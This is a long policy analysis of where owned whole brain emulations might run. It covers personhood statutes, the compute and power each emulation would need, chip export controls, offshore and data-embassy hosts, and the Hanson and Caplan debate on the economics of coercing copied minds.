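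None of the sponsors seems to have been thinking of emulations. Idaho's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights and a brothel staffed by robots, and said the farming industry had raised the issue with her. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", and she had to insert "nonhuman". Tennessee's sponsors mentioned robot chief executives and chatbots on ballot papers, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The votes were still lopsided, at 93 to 2 in one recorded vote on Tennessee's bill, according to FastDemocracy, and 94 to 2 in Oklahoma's House. Sympathy for a particular human being might change some of those votes, but the economist Bryan Caplan predicts that legal systems will not see emulations as human.

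Future legislatures can repeal these laws, which would also have to give way if federal courts ever held that the constitutional ban on slavery covers emulations. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which also represented the Colorado elephants, sued to strike down Utah's law. It argues that legislators may not dictate to judges how to decide questions of personhood (Davis 2025, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*). The case was still pending in June 2026. Utah could also protect emulations without making them persons. One of the bill's supporters pointed out that the state already has ways to ensure humane treatment of animals without giving them the rights of a person. A similar cruelty law would forbid torturing the accountant, but she would still be somebody's property.

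This classification has a drawback for owners, because if an emulated accountant is a tool, they are responsible for what she does. A free accountant who embezzled from a client could go to prison herself. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes. California already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

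### Four kinds of permissive host

A country can be permissive because its law doesn't address emulations, it has chosen to allow them, it doesn't enforce the relevant law, or it has set up a zone with different rules. Someone about to spend billions on hardware would not find these equally attractive.

Having no law on emulations is the most common position and the least secure, because a single judgment could change it. That happened with slavery in England in 1772, when no statute either allowed or forbade it. James Somerset's owner had put him on a ship in the Thames to be sold in Jamaica. Lord Mansfield freed him, holding that slavery was so odious that only "positive law", meaning explicit legislation, could support it. A judge who thought of the accountant as a human being could rule the same way in any country without a statute on emulations. But Somerset had godparents who went to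 court for him, and nobody in the courtroom disputed that he was a man. An emulation might have neither advantage.

Tennessee's statute removes much of that risk, which makes the state a more attractive host today than most countries with no law on the subject. Tennessee also has some of the hardware, since xAI built its Colossus cluster there. The statute does not expressly give anyone title to an emulation, but it excludes her from every state law that protects only "persons" as the state code defines them.

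An owner has no legal rights under a ban on ownership, even if officials don't enforce it. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981 but didn't make it a crime until 2007, and prosecutions since then have been rare. An owner who relies on this kind of tolerance cannot go to court if a rival steals his files, and the next government may charge him. Non-enforcement would suit someone hiding a few instances better than someone building a data centre.

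Special zones offer more certainty, but usually within limits set by the country around them. Dubai's international financial centre has its own civil and commercial law, but the criminal law of the United Arab Emirates still applies there. A ban on slavery is normally part of criminal law, so a zone like this could not lift one. On a smaller scale, the Utah Legislature (2024) allowed a state office to make agreements that let a company use AI despite a law that might get in the way. If Utah ever protected emulations, a company might ask for such an agreement, but the agreement could not waive federal law.

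### Why the protecting state moves first

As long as every country is permissive, the owner of an emulation has no legal reason to move it abroad. He may still move it for cheap electricity, but that is ordinary trade. Regulatory arbitrage begins only when some state starts to protect emulations. Every state that has done nothing then becomes an alternative, without having to pass a law or even be aware of the change.

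There are hardly any rules to loosen at present, so "race to the bottom" is an odd description of the early stages. The danger is that no state wants to be the first to introduce stricter ones, because its legislators expect the work to move elsewhere and the emulations to end up no better off.

Owners would also have warning of a law to free emulations. A legislature typically debates a bill for months and then allows time to comply, whereas an owner might be able to send a mind file abroad within hours. Many of the emulations the law was meant to free might therefore be running in other countries by the time it took effect. The state could ban exports on the day it announced the bill, just as some tax changes take effect on the day they are announced, or it could apply the law to owners who had already left. It could also legislate before anyone has made an emulation, when there are no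 owners to lobby against the law and no files to move.

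## What a permissive host needs: chips, power, connections and protection

On 2026 hardware, running one emulated person at human speed would probably take an entire data centre. Its size would depend on how much of the brain's detail the emulation has to keep.

### Running one, a thousand and a million

NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt site filled with 40,000 of its newest AI chips, the Rubin generation. Together the chips can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and hold 12 petabytes of fast memory. That works out at 2.5 kilowatts of power and 0.3 terabytes of memory per chip.

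The table divides an emulation's needs by those figures. An emulation has to fit in memory as well as run fast enough, so each row uses whichever requirement calls for more chips. Four rows use the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute. The fifth uses the 2026 essay's estimate of 20,000 H100 chips, which together hold 1.6 petabytes.

| What the model tracks | Rubin chips for one | Power for one | Power for a thousand | Power for a million |
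|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 170 | 0.4 MW | 420 MW | 420 GW |
| Wiring, compressed (2026 essay) | 5,300 | 13 MW | 13 GW | 13 TW |
| Every neuron and connection | 27,000 | 67 MW | 67 GW | 67 TW |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 2.5 million | 6.3 GW | 6.3 TW | 6,300 TW |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 2.5 billion | 6.3 TW | 6,300 TW | 6.3 million TW |

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Nobody could run a million emulations on today's chips at any of these levels except possibly the first, which would take 420 gigawatts, close to the average output of the United States. According to AI Impacts (2015), the experts at the roadmap's workshop thought the last three rows the most plausible, which would make an early start less likely.

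Most of the jump from 67 megawatts to 6.3 gigawatts comes from the roadmap's assumption that each neuron is split into about 10,000 compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues use five compartments per neuron in their moderately detailed model, because many researchers think a handful is enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its body. They therefore estimate that the model would need a cluster like Colossus, whose original 100,000 H100s had 8 petabytes of memory, the same as the third row. They warn that a faithful model could need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

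Memory is the tighter limit in the first three rows. Emulating every neuron and connection would need 250 Rubin chips for the arithmetic but 27,000 to hold the data. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap projected that $1 million would buy 8 petabytes of memory by 2019. But El Capitan, an American supercomputer that entered service in 2024, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million.

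Moving the data is also a problem. NVIDIA's site can read 800 petabytes a second, enough to go through its whole memory 67 times a second. A simulation that updates everything every tenth of a millisecond would have to do this 10,000 times a second, so it would run about 150 times slower than a brain. Programmers can avoid most of this reading by updating a connection only when a signal arrives. If each of 10¹⁵ connections carries one signal a second and takes up 8 bytes, the machine has to read only 8 petabytes a second. This approach does not reduce the memory needed, but Zanichelli and colleagues think it could also cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. It works poorly for some neuron models and helps less when neurons fire often.

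Copies of the same person could share some memory. In the roadmap's estimate for emulating every neuron and connection, half of the 8 bytes for each connection record which neurons it joins. Two instances of the accountant on one machine could share this wiring list until learning changed their wiring, which would save at most half of the second instance's memory.

An owner who doesn't need speed can use fewer chips and less power. If the emulation had to track electrical state at the roadmap's level of detail, 33,000 chips drawing 83 megawatts could hold it and run it at about one seventy-fifth of human speed. An hour of questioning would then take about three days, which is too slow for work such as tax returns but might be fast enough for a thief who wants the emulated person's passwords.

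*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Amazon refitted the whole site with Rubin chips, it could run 78 emulations at 13 megawatts each, or 15 at 67 megawatts each. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Refitted the same way, they could run about 1,200 emulations at the lower power or 240 at the higher. Cooling and other overheads would add 20 to 50 per cent to the electricity needed.

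One site of 13 or even 67 megawatts would be fairly easy to overlook. Epoch AI finds data centres through permits, company announcements and satellite pictures of their cooling equipment, and it says those under 100 megawatts are harder to find. A thousand emulations would need roughly 130 such sites, or a few campuses larger than any today.

### Who supplies the hardware

A host that can buy finished chips needs only money, a building and a power line. If its suppliers cut it off, it has to make the chips itself, then the machines that make them, and so on up the supply chain.

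| What the host needs | Main makers | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States; Huawei in China | The United States or China |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan; Samsung in South Korea; SMIC in China | Taiwan or South Korea, and the United States through its toolmakers |
| Lithography machines for the finest chips | ASML in the Netherlands | The Netherlands and the United States |
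| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the United States | South Korea and the United States |
| Turbines and transformers | Firms in the United States, Europe, Japan and China | No single state |
| Undersea cables | Firms in the United States, France, Japan and China | The state where the far end comes ashore |

The tightest bottleneck in chip supply is lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern on silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use for the most advanced patterns, and the Dutch government has never licensed the export of one to China. The United States has the widest reach, because its foreign direct product rule lets it require a licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, which nearly every advanced chip factory uses.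 In 2020 the US government used the rule to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making chips for Huawei, a Chinese one.

Power equipment gives outsiders less control. Buyers of large gas turbines may wait years for delivery, but a state with money can choose among several suppliers or use solar panels and batteries from China.

Selling the accountant's work takes little cable capacity. A voice call needs perhaps 100 kilobits a second, so a million emulations talking to clients at once would use 100 gigabits a second, a small fraction of what one modern undersea cable carries. But the country at the other end of a cable can refuse the connection. In 2020 American security agencies opposed a licence for the Hong Kong leg of a cable from Los Angeles, and Google and Meta (then Facebook) used only its branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. An isolated host could send traffic through a neighbour,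 or by satellite if the satellite's operator agreed.

An embargo would take years to work because the host would keep the chips it already has. When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted it roughly 200 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 8 per cent a year. At that rate, a host with no replacements would still have about half its chips after eight years. It would fall behind on cost long before then, as states outside the embargo bought better chips.

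### What American chip controls have achieved

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China to slow China's military and AI industry. It has shown no interest in emulations, but it could use the same export rules against a permissive host.

Under the October 2023 version of US export rules, the Commerce Department scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Exporting a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more requires a licence for China and several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the slower H20 for Chinese buyers, but the US government blocked its export to China in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer. In January 2026 the department said it would consider Chinese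 orders case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, including the H200, subject to volume limits and testing in the United States. By Nvidia's figures, a Rubin chip scores at least 64,000.

President Trump had announced the H200 decision in December 2025, saying the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. A later president could make a similar offer to a permissive host, so a protecting state could not count on American controls to deny that host chips.

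Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, the median would be enough to run seven emulations. Prosecutors see only part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, probably around 5,000 chips, or about a quarter of what one emulation would need.

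Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them. The engineers who flew to Malaysia with their hard drives used chips that stayed in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but it was aimed at Chinese customers and would not stop an American from renting servers abroad to run an emulated person he owned. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration came closer to addressing mind theft, because it treated a file as a controlled good. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

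The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed to make some kind of location check on chips compulsory. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software for customers who wanted such a check. The simplest method is to time a message between the chip and a server at a known location. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because a roundabout route or a busy network also causes delay. A location check could expose chips that had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but finding out what a chip in Abu Dhabi was running would require inspecting the data centre.

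The controls have also pushed China to make its own chips. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026. The 910C does arithmetic about four-fifths as fast as an H100 but has more memory, at 128 gigabytes. If Huawei met that plan, the chips it made that year would have enough memory for 48 emulations at 1.6 petabytes each. Much would depend on whether Chinese firms could learn to make high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted from export to China in December 2024. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Export controls have kept China behind, but a determined great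 power seems able to keep developing its own chip industry despite them.

### Great powers, Gulf states and special zones

The United States may be the best-equipped permissive host. It designs the leading chips and has most of the data centers that Epoch AI tracks, although Epoch searches less thoroughly for small ones. Colossus 2, the second largest Epoch tracks at about 946 megawatts, is in Memphis, Tennessee, where the state code says that a software program is not a person. An owner of emulations there would need no foreign haven unless Congress or the federal courts intervened. If they did and the owner moved abroad, the US government would still have more power than any other over the chips available there.

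China is the only other country that could keep a large population of emulations running against American opposition. It generates about a third of the world's electricity and adds capacity faster than any other country, but it is short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei campus had the computing power of 130,000 H100 chips in January 2026. That would run six emulations, compared with 38 at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, the largest data centre in May 2026.

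The Gulf states have cheap energy, money and land, but they buy their chips from American companies. Epoch AI projects that a campus in Abu Dhabi, owned by the Emirati firm G42 and intended for OpenAI, will reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028. The first figure would be enough for 12 emulations and the second for 100. In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's then newest chips, on security and reporting conditions. It could attach a condition about emulations to the next licence. The Gulf states also depend on others for protection. In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain, which suggests that a host would need air defences.

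Special economic zones can have plenty of hardware if the country around them does. DayOne's data centre at Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, had computing power equivalent to about 280,000 H100 chips in April 2026, and Epoch AI expected this to reach 490,000 by October. Malaysia and Singapore created a special economic zone covering the area in 2025, mainly to offer lower taxes and easier movement across the border. The zone gets its electricity from the Malaysian grid, and Malaysian criminal law applies there.

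Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, had far more legal freedom, with its own business rules and private arbitration in place of ordinary courts, but it never had a large data centre. Honduras repealed the law behind it in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court declared the law unconstitutional in 2024. Investors in a billion-dollar emulation business would take this history into account.

### Ships, platforms and satellites

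A ship on the high seas is under the law of the state whose flag it flies, so an owner could choose Panama or Liberia, as shipowners do. If it flies no flag, any navy may board and inspect it. A fixed platform offers less freedom, because the coastal state has jurisdiction over such installations within 200 nautical miles of land, and the water beyond that is usually too deep for anything that doesn't float.

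A ship could power one emulation. Large cruise ships have engines of more than 60 megawatts, and generating the 13 megawatts for one emulation would burn about 64 tonnes of fuel a day, delivered by tanker. The largest floating power station, moored in Ghana, generates about 470 megawatts, so a thousand emulations would need 28 stations of that size. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and a partner announced plans to turn a ship into a floating data centre of up to 73 megawatts, powered from shore or from another vessel. It might hold five emulations, but it would spend most of its time in a country's port.

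Police would find it harder to reach a computer in orbit, but it would still be subject to national law. Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty provides that the state on whose registry a space object is carried "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object, and over any personnel thereof". The accountant would be under that state's law whether a court classed her as equipment or personnel. Article VI also makes states responsible for their companies' space activities and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities.

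Only a launching state can register a satellite, which limits an owner's ability to choose a lax registry. The treaties define a launching state as one that launches the satellite, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A small permissive state could qualify by paying for a launch on another country's rocket. That country could still refuse to carry the satellite, and the United States already reviews payloads before licensing a launch.

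Computing in orbit is at an early stage. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud put a single H100 chip into orbit, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. A 13-megawatt emulation would use roughly a hundred times the electrical power of the International Space Station. In constant sunlight it would need about 33,000 square metres of solar panels, if the cells turned 30 per cent of the light into electricity, and about 16,000 square metres of radiator at room temperature to shed the heat. Engineers could spread the panels over many satellites, but chips running one mind have to exchange signals constantly, so the satellites would have to fly in close formation. They would be hard to raid and also hard to repair.

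### Data embassies

In every case so far, the hardware's location or flag determines which law applies. Under a data embassy treaty, the host state instead agrees that another state's law will govern certain servers on its soil and that its own officials will stay out.

Estonia set up the first data embassy after cyberattacks in 2007 brought down government and bank websites. Many of its official records exist only in digital form, so an invasion could destroy them. It considered keeping copies in its ordinary embassies, but these lacked secure buildings and trained staff. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg, which both parliaments ratified, and it now keeps copies of its population, land, business and court records, among others, in a Luxembourg data centre. The existing conventions on diplomats and consulates did not clearly cover servers, so the two governments wrote their own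 terms, modelled on those conventions. In 2018 Bahrain instead passed a law that lets foreign customers keep their data in Bahraini data centres under their own country's law.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, proposed in April 2025, is broader and describes three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use. In the second, a company would run one under an agreement between the Saudi and foreign governments. In the third, a Saudi provider would serve private customers whose data came under the law of a Saudi-approved foreign state.

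A protecting state could use such an arrangement to give its emulations cheap power while preserving their rights. If Estonia protected emulations and had a hub near Riyadh, the accountant could run there as a free person under Estonian law, even if Saudi officials still regarded her as data. She would have to trust those officials not to cut the power, so she would be wise to keep a backup in Tallinn.

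The arrangement would work equally well in reverse. A poor state with permissive laws could offer its legal system to a rich state with chips and power, and owners would keep their emulations in the rich state under the poor state's law. The rich state would collect rent without legalising ownership itself, which would appeal to a government that wanted the business without a political argument at home. It would also let a country with no hardware become a permissive host.

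The arrangement has two weak points. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that states may not contract out of, and lawyers widely regard the ban on slavery as one. If the ban covers emulations, an agreement made to shelter their owners would be void. The rich state could also end the arrangement under foreign pressure and send in its own police, so an owner would be exposed to the politics of two countries.

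### Where experts expect digital minds

Only one survey comes close to covering where emulations would run, and it is about a different kind of mind. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) questioned 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience and asked where these would mainly be produced ten years after the first one. The median answers were 40 per cent in the United States, 30 per cent in China, 10 per cent in Europe and 10 per cent everywhere else. Of the 57 who answered, 34 gave the United States a larger share than China, and 15 gave China the larger share.

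Some respondents thought China might go further because it would face fewer ethical constraints. Others expected firms to move production to wherever energy or labour was cheap, or suggested the oceans and space, partly because they would have fewer rules. Both of those suggestions resemble the argument about permissive hosts, but the median for everywhere outside the three leading regions was only 10 per cent.

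The survey question fits emulations badly. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and respondents' median estimate of the chance that a brain simulation would come first was only 15 per cent. The survey counted a digital mind as produced where the system first became one. For an emulation, that might be the clinic that scanned the brain, even if a million copies ran on another continent. The sample also leaned towards people who already take digital minds seriously, and of the 50 who gave a location, 42 lived in the United States or Britain. Their answers are reasonable evidence that the countries leading in AI would also lead in emulation, but little evidence of where an owner would go after a leading country banned ownership.

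### Who could run a few and who could run an economy

Many hosts could run a few emulations. A site with 20,000 H100s, which draw about 25 megawatts with their servers, would cost a government or a large company under a billion dollars, most of it for chips. A zone in Malaysia could run a few emulations today if someone had a mind file. A ship registered in a friendly country could run one if it had regular fuel, and smugglers have already moved enough chips for several. Trade controls would not reliably prevent this, and a small site might never be noticed.

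An economy of emulations needs far more than a single emulation does, though perhaps fewer instances than one would expect. An owner who restarts a rested copy of an emulated accountant whenever the running one tires can get 168 hours of work a week from hardware that would give a free emulation's employer 40. A thousand running instances would therefore do the work of about 4,200 full-time staff. On today's chips they would need at least 13 gigawatts, which only the United States and China could plausibly supply within a few years. Nobody would buy their work at today's efficiency anyway, because the 13 megawatts for each instance would cost $650 an hour in electricity alone, at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

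Better hardware would change this. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so much greater efficiency is physically possible. If chips became 10,000 times more efficient, an emulation would need 1.3 kilowatts and a million would fit on a 1.3-gigawatt campus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic has improved threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. If efficiency improved at those rates, a 10,000-fold gain would take 17 years at the faster rate and 39 at the slower. Abu Dhabi could then run an economy on one site, and 140,000 smuggled new chips would hold 70,000 emulated people rather than seven.

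Data centres in other countries would get the same improvement. A state with a hundredth of the world's computing would still have about a hundredth of the world's emulations, unless states that protect emulations left their own chips idle or used them for something else. For owned emulations to outnumber free ones, the permissive host would probably have to be a great power or a state that the great powers kept supplying.

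## When the laxest rules would spread to other countries

Even a well-equipped host will attract little business unless owning an emulation there costs less than hiring a free one at home.

### When owning abroad beats hiring at home

Take one hour of the emulated accountant's work, and let *h* be the cost of the hardware that runs her for that hour, including power and cooling. If she is free, her employer pays *h* plus *s*, the cost of protection. If he owns a copy of her abroad, he pays no wage, but his hardware may cost more by some fraction *r*. He also has to allow for *e*, the penalties and trade barriers he can expect, *d*, the cost of distance, and *q*, the value of the work he loses because she works under coercion. Owning her is cheaper if

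h + s > h + rh + e + d + q

The *h* on each side cancels, which leaves

s > rh + e + d + q

Suppose *h* is 1, *r* is 0.2, *e* is 0.25, *d* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.7. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate them. The table compares two values of *s*. The higher, 3, is the most Hanson expects in a mature market, where he thinks almost all wages would be within about four times the cost of hardware.

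| Cost of an hour's work | s = 3 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Free emulation at home | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Owned emulation abroad | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Owner's saving | 2.3 | −0.4 |

If *s* is 3, protecting states would have to raise expected penalties and trade barriers about tenfold, from 0.25 to 2.55, to cancel the owner's saving. If *s* is 0.3, he loses money even without penalties or trade barriers, because his other extra costs come to 0.45.

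Besides pay, *s* includes the cost of running an emulation while she is off work. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. If the free accountant runs at the same speed for the other 12, her employer in effect pays for two hours of hardware per hour of work, which adds 1 to *s*. An owner avoids this by restarting rested copies. Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy that is made for a short task and then ended or retired, and he estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

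Free emulations might use spurs too. Hanson thinks they would see a spur's end as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death. A protecting state would have to decide whether to accept their consent. If it treated ending a spur as homicide, employers would have to pay for rest or for keeping finished spurs running, and *s* would rise. As a compromise, it could let spurs retire at very low speed. Running a spur at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much, though a thousand retired spurs would together cost as much as one worker at human speed.

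Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that it would not always be appropriate to apply human norms to digital minds unchanged. For example, if hardware costs $1 an hour, a minimum wage of $15 makes *s* equal to 14, and almost any permissive host would be cheaper. A state that gave emulations freedom and safety but no minimum wage would be much harder to undercut.

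### Why low wages might make slavery unprofitable

Someone who owns the accountant instead of hiring her saves her wage, minus whatever he spends on keeping control of her. Hanson argues that emulations' wages would be so low that owners would gain little.

Hanson's reasoning starts with a free emulated accountant willing to copy herself for any job that pays more than some minimum. If accountants earn ten times the cost of their hardware, she and her rivals make more copies until pay falls close to the lowest that any capable accountant will accept. Being unusually good doesn't help her for long, because a brilliant accountant costs no more to copy than a mediocre one. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that smarter or healthier workers would lose most of the extra pay they get today.

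Wages would start out higher than that, however. Hanson expects them to fall to within four times hardware cost by the time about 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Suppose hardware costs $5 an hour, human accountants charge $60, and only three accountants have been scanned. Free emulations of those three could ask for $50, ten times the cost of their hardware. A permissive host would therefore be most attractive in the early years, when legislators were still writing the law.

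Hanson's argument also depends on states that protect emulations letting them copy themselves. Such a state might restrict copying to protect its human accountants from competition. That would keep the wages of free emulations high and give employers a much stronger reason to buy owned ones abroad.

Even when wages are low, small differences in cost could matter a lot. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that when emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, a line of copies that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others for it. By the same logic, an owner who saved 1 per cent could take over a market in which customers cared only about price. But a commenter on *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that if slave work costs $100 and free work $101, a slight preference for free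 labour or a minor legal hurdle is enough to reverse the choice. Both are right. Low wages alone don't make offshore ownership uncompetitive, but they mean that a small added cost could.

Owners might not keep the savings. If many of them competed in the permissive host, the price of an accountant's hour would fall towards 1.7 in the example where *s* is 3, and customers would get most of the gain. Many of those customers would live in protecting states, where they could vote and lobby against restrictions on the trade.

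### Whether coercion works on skilled people

Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves in effect. He thinks legal systems would not treat them as human because most people would not see them as human, and that their creators would choose docile brains to copy. On Econlib (2016) he predicts people would treat emulations worse than other mammals, and more like video-game characters. This doesn't trouble him because he doubts emulations would be conscious.

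If Caplan is right about the law, a permissive host would have few or no protecting states to undercut. His argument about coercion matters more here because it bears on *q*.

An overseer who sees a slave miss a quota usually can't tell whether she was lazy or unable to meet it. Caplan writes on Econlib (2016) that if the overseer threatened to kill everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile, he would have to kill 90 per cent of his slaves. Copying would solve this problem. He could start a few dozen copies of the accountant, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and record what they achieve. He could then demand as much from every later copy and punish any that fell short.

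Hanson's evidence against this is his review of the economics of slavery. He found that owners who controlled every action and relied on pain mostly used slaves for work like rowing, mining and picking cotton. Where the work needed judgement or care, owners more often let slaves make their own decisions and keep some of what they earned. Some slaves in southern US cities paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of their income and otherwise largely ran their own lives. Hanson expects most jobs for emulations to be complex, and thinks an employer could get much the same result by giving a free emulation a loan.

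Some of Robin Hanson's history is unreliable. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of the review's statements "simply wrong". For example, Hanson put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted roughly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. The observation about complex jobs doesn't depend on that figure.

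Before he wrote the review, Hanson had cited research on motivating workers, and Caplan had objected that it mostly studies people who are free to quit. Caplan's counterexample was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked under threat of death and succeeded quickly, testing a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But spies had given them an American design, and Stalin rewarded them with money, cars and country houses. The programme shows that skilled people can do excellent work while terrified, but not that they would have done less without the terror.

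The test on a few dozen copies works best when the owner can measure output immediately, as he could by weighing picked cotton. A mistake in a tax return may go unnoticed until an audit years later. The owner could check one return in twenty by having five copies prepare it and comparing the results, which would add a fifth to his hardware bill. But identical copies might all hold back by the same amount without communicating.

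Speed makes supervision harder too. Peter McCluskey, replying to Caplan, pointed out that the owner would be watching people who think much faster than he does. If the accountant runs at 1,000 times human speed and the owner checks on her once a day, she experiences 2.7 years between checks. He would need emulated overseers, who might sympathise with her. He could instead run her at human speed for about the same cost per hour of work. But he would then lose any business that depended on speed.

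Another reader, Hesse Kassel, argued on Econlib that slaves should produce at least as much as free workers, because an owner can offer every reward an employer can and can also make threats. But a slave cannot go to court to enforce a promised reward, so she has less reason to believe she will get it.

An emulation's owner may not need her to believe a slave owner's promise. He could wake each copy in a familiar office, tell her that she is a free employee, give her an hour's work and then end her before she had reason to doubt him. She would be as motivated as a free worker, and *q* would be close to zero. The deception would be harder to maintain if she dealt with outsiders or needed to remember clients from one month to the next. But for short, self-contained tasks, the possibility of such deception weakens Hanson's point that slavery hurts motivation.

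Hanson and Caplan also disagree about docility. Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't need to spend anything on frightening them. Hanson found no data on what buyers paid for docility, though they did pay more for artisan skills. He notes that docile people tend to be more neurotic and less open to new ideas, and that neurotic people are generally less productive. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone killed people to scan them, the first emulations would come from volunteers who expected decent treatment. But he concedes elsewhere that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector.

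Neither of them has evidence about coercing skilled workers whom an owner can copy and restart, because no such workers exist. In the example where *s* is 0.3, ownership abroad would be profitable only if Caplan were right by a wide margin. The owner's other costs come to 0.5, so coercion would have to raise the value of the accountant's output by more than 0.2, a fifth of her hardware cost. If *s* were 3, ownership abroad would be profitable almost regardless of which of them is right.

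### How fast a permissive host could overtake the rest

A permissive host could also pressure other countries by growing faster than they do. Shulman argues that national rules on emulations could have large economic costs. If economies double every few weeks, a country without those rules could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other governments might then abandon their own rules, or the lax country might spread its values, by force if necessary.

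The result depends on what the other countries are doing in the meantime. If *R* is the ratio of the rest of the world's output to the host's, and the two double every *T*₁ and *T*₀ days respectively, the host catches up after

log₂ *R* ÷ (1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*₁) days

If every other country bans emulations and its economy stands still, a host with 0.1 per cent of world output that doubles every month would match the rest of the world combined in about ten months. If the other countries instead allow free emulations and double every 30 days, a host that starts with 1 per cent and doubles every 27 days would need almost five years, which is longer than the year or two that Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last.

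| What other countries do | Host's starting share | Host's growth | Time to match the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban emulations and stand still | 0.1% | Doubles every 30 days | 10 months |
| Allow free emulations and double every 30 days | 1% | Doubles every 27 days | 4.9 years |
| Allow free emulations and double every 30 days | 1% | Doubles every 23.6 days | 2 years |
| Ban emulations and grow 3% a year | 0.1% | 6% a year | 240 years |

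Doubling in 27 days instead of 30 means growing about 11 per cent faster. In a simple economy where growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested, that gap would arise if free emulations elsewhere consumed 10 per cent of output and owners in the host country reinvested all of theirs. The host would catch up within two years only if free emulations elsewhere consumed about 21 per cent. Owners would probably spend some of their profits, which would slow the host down.

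Shulman's warning therefore applies much more strongly to countries that ban emulations than to countries that free them. Even a ban might be reversible. If other governments lifted their bans after five months, the host would have about 3 per cent of world output. Its share would stay at that level if every economy then doubled at the same rate, though countries that had neglected their chip industries might take a while to reach that rate. Governments could lift their bans and still forbid anyone to own an emulation.

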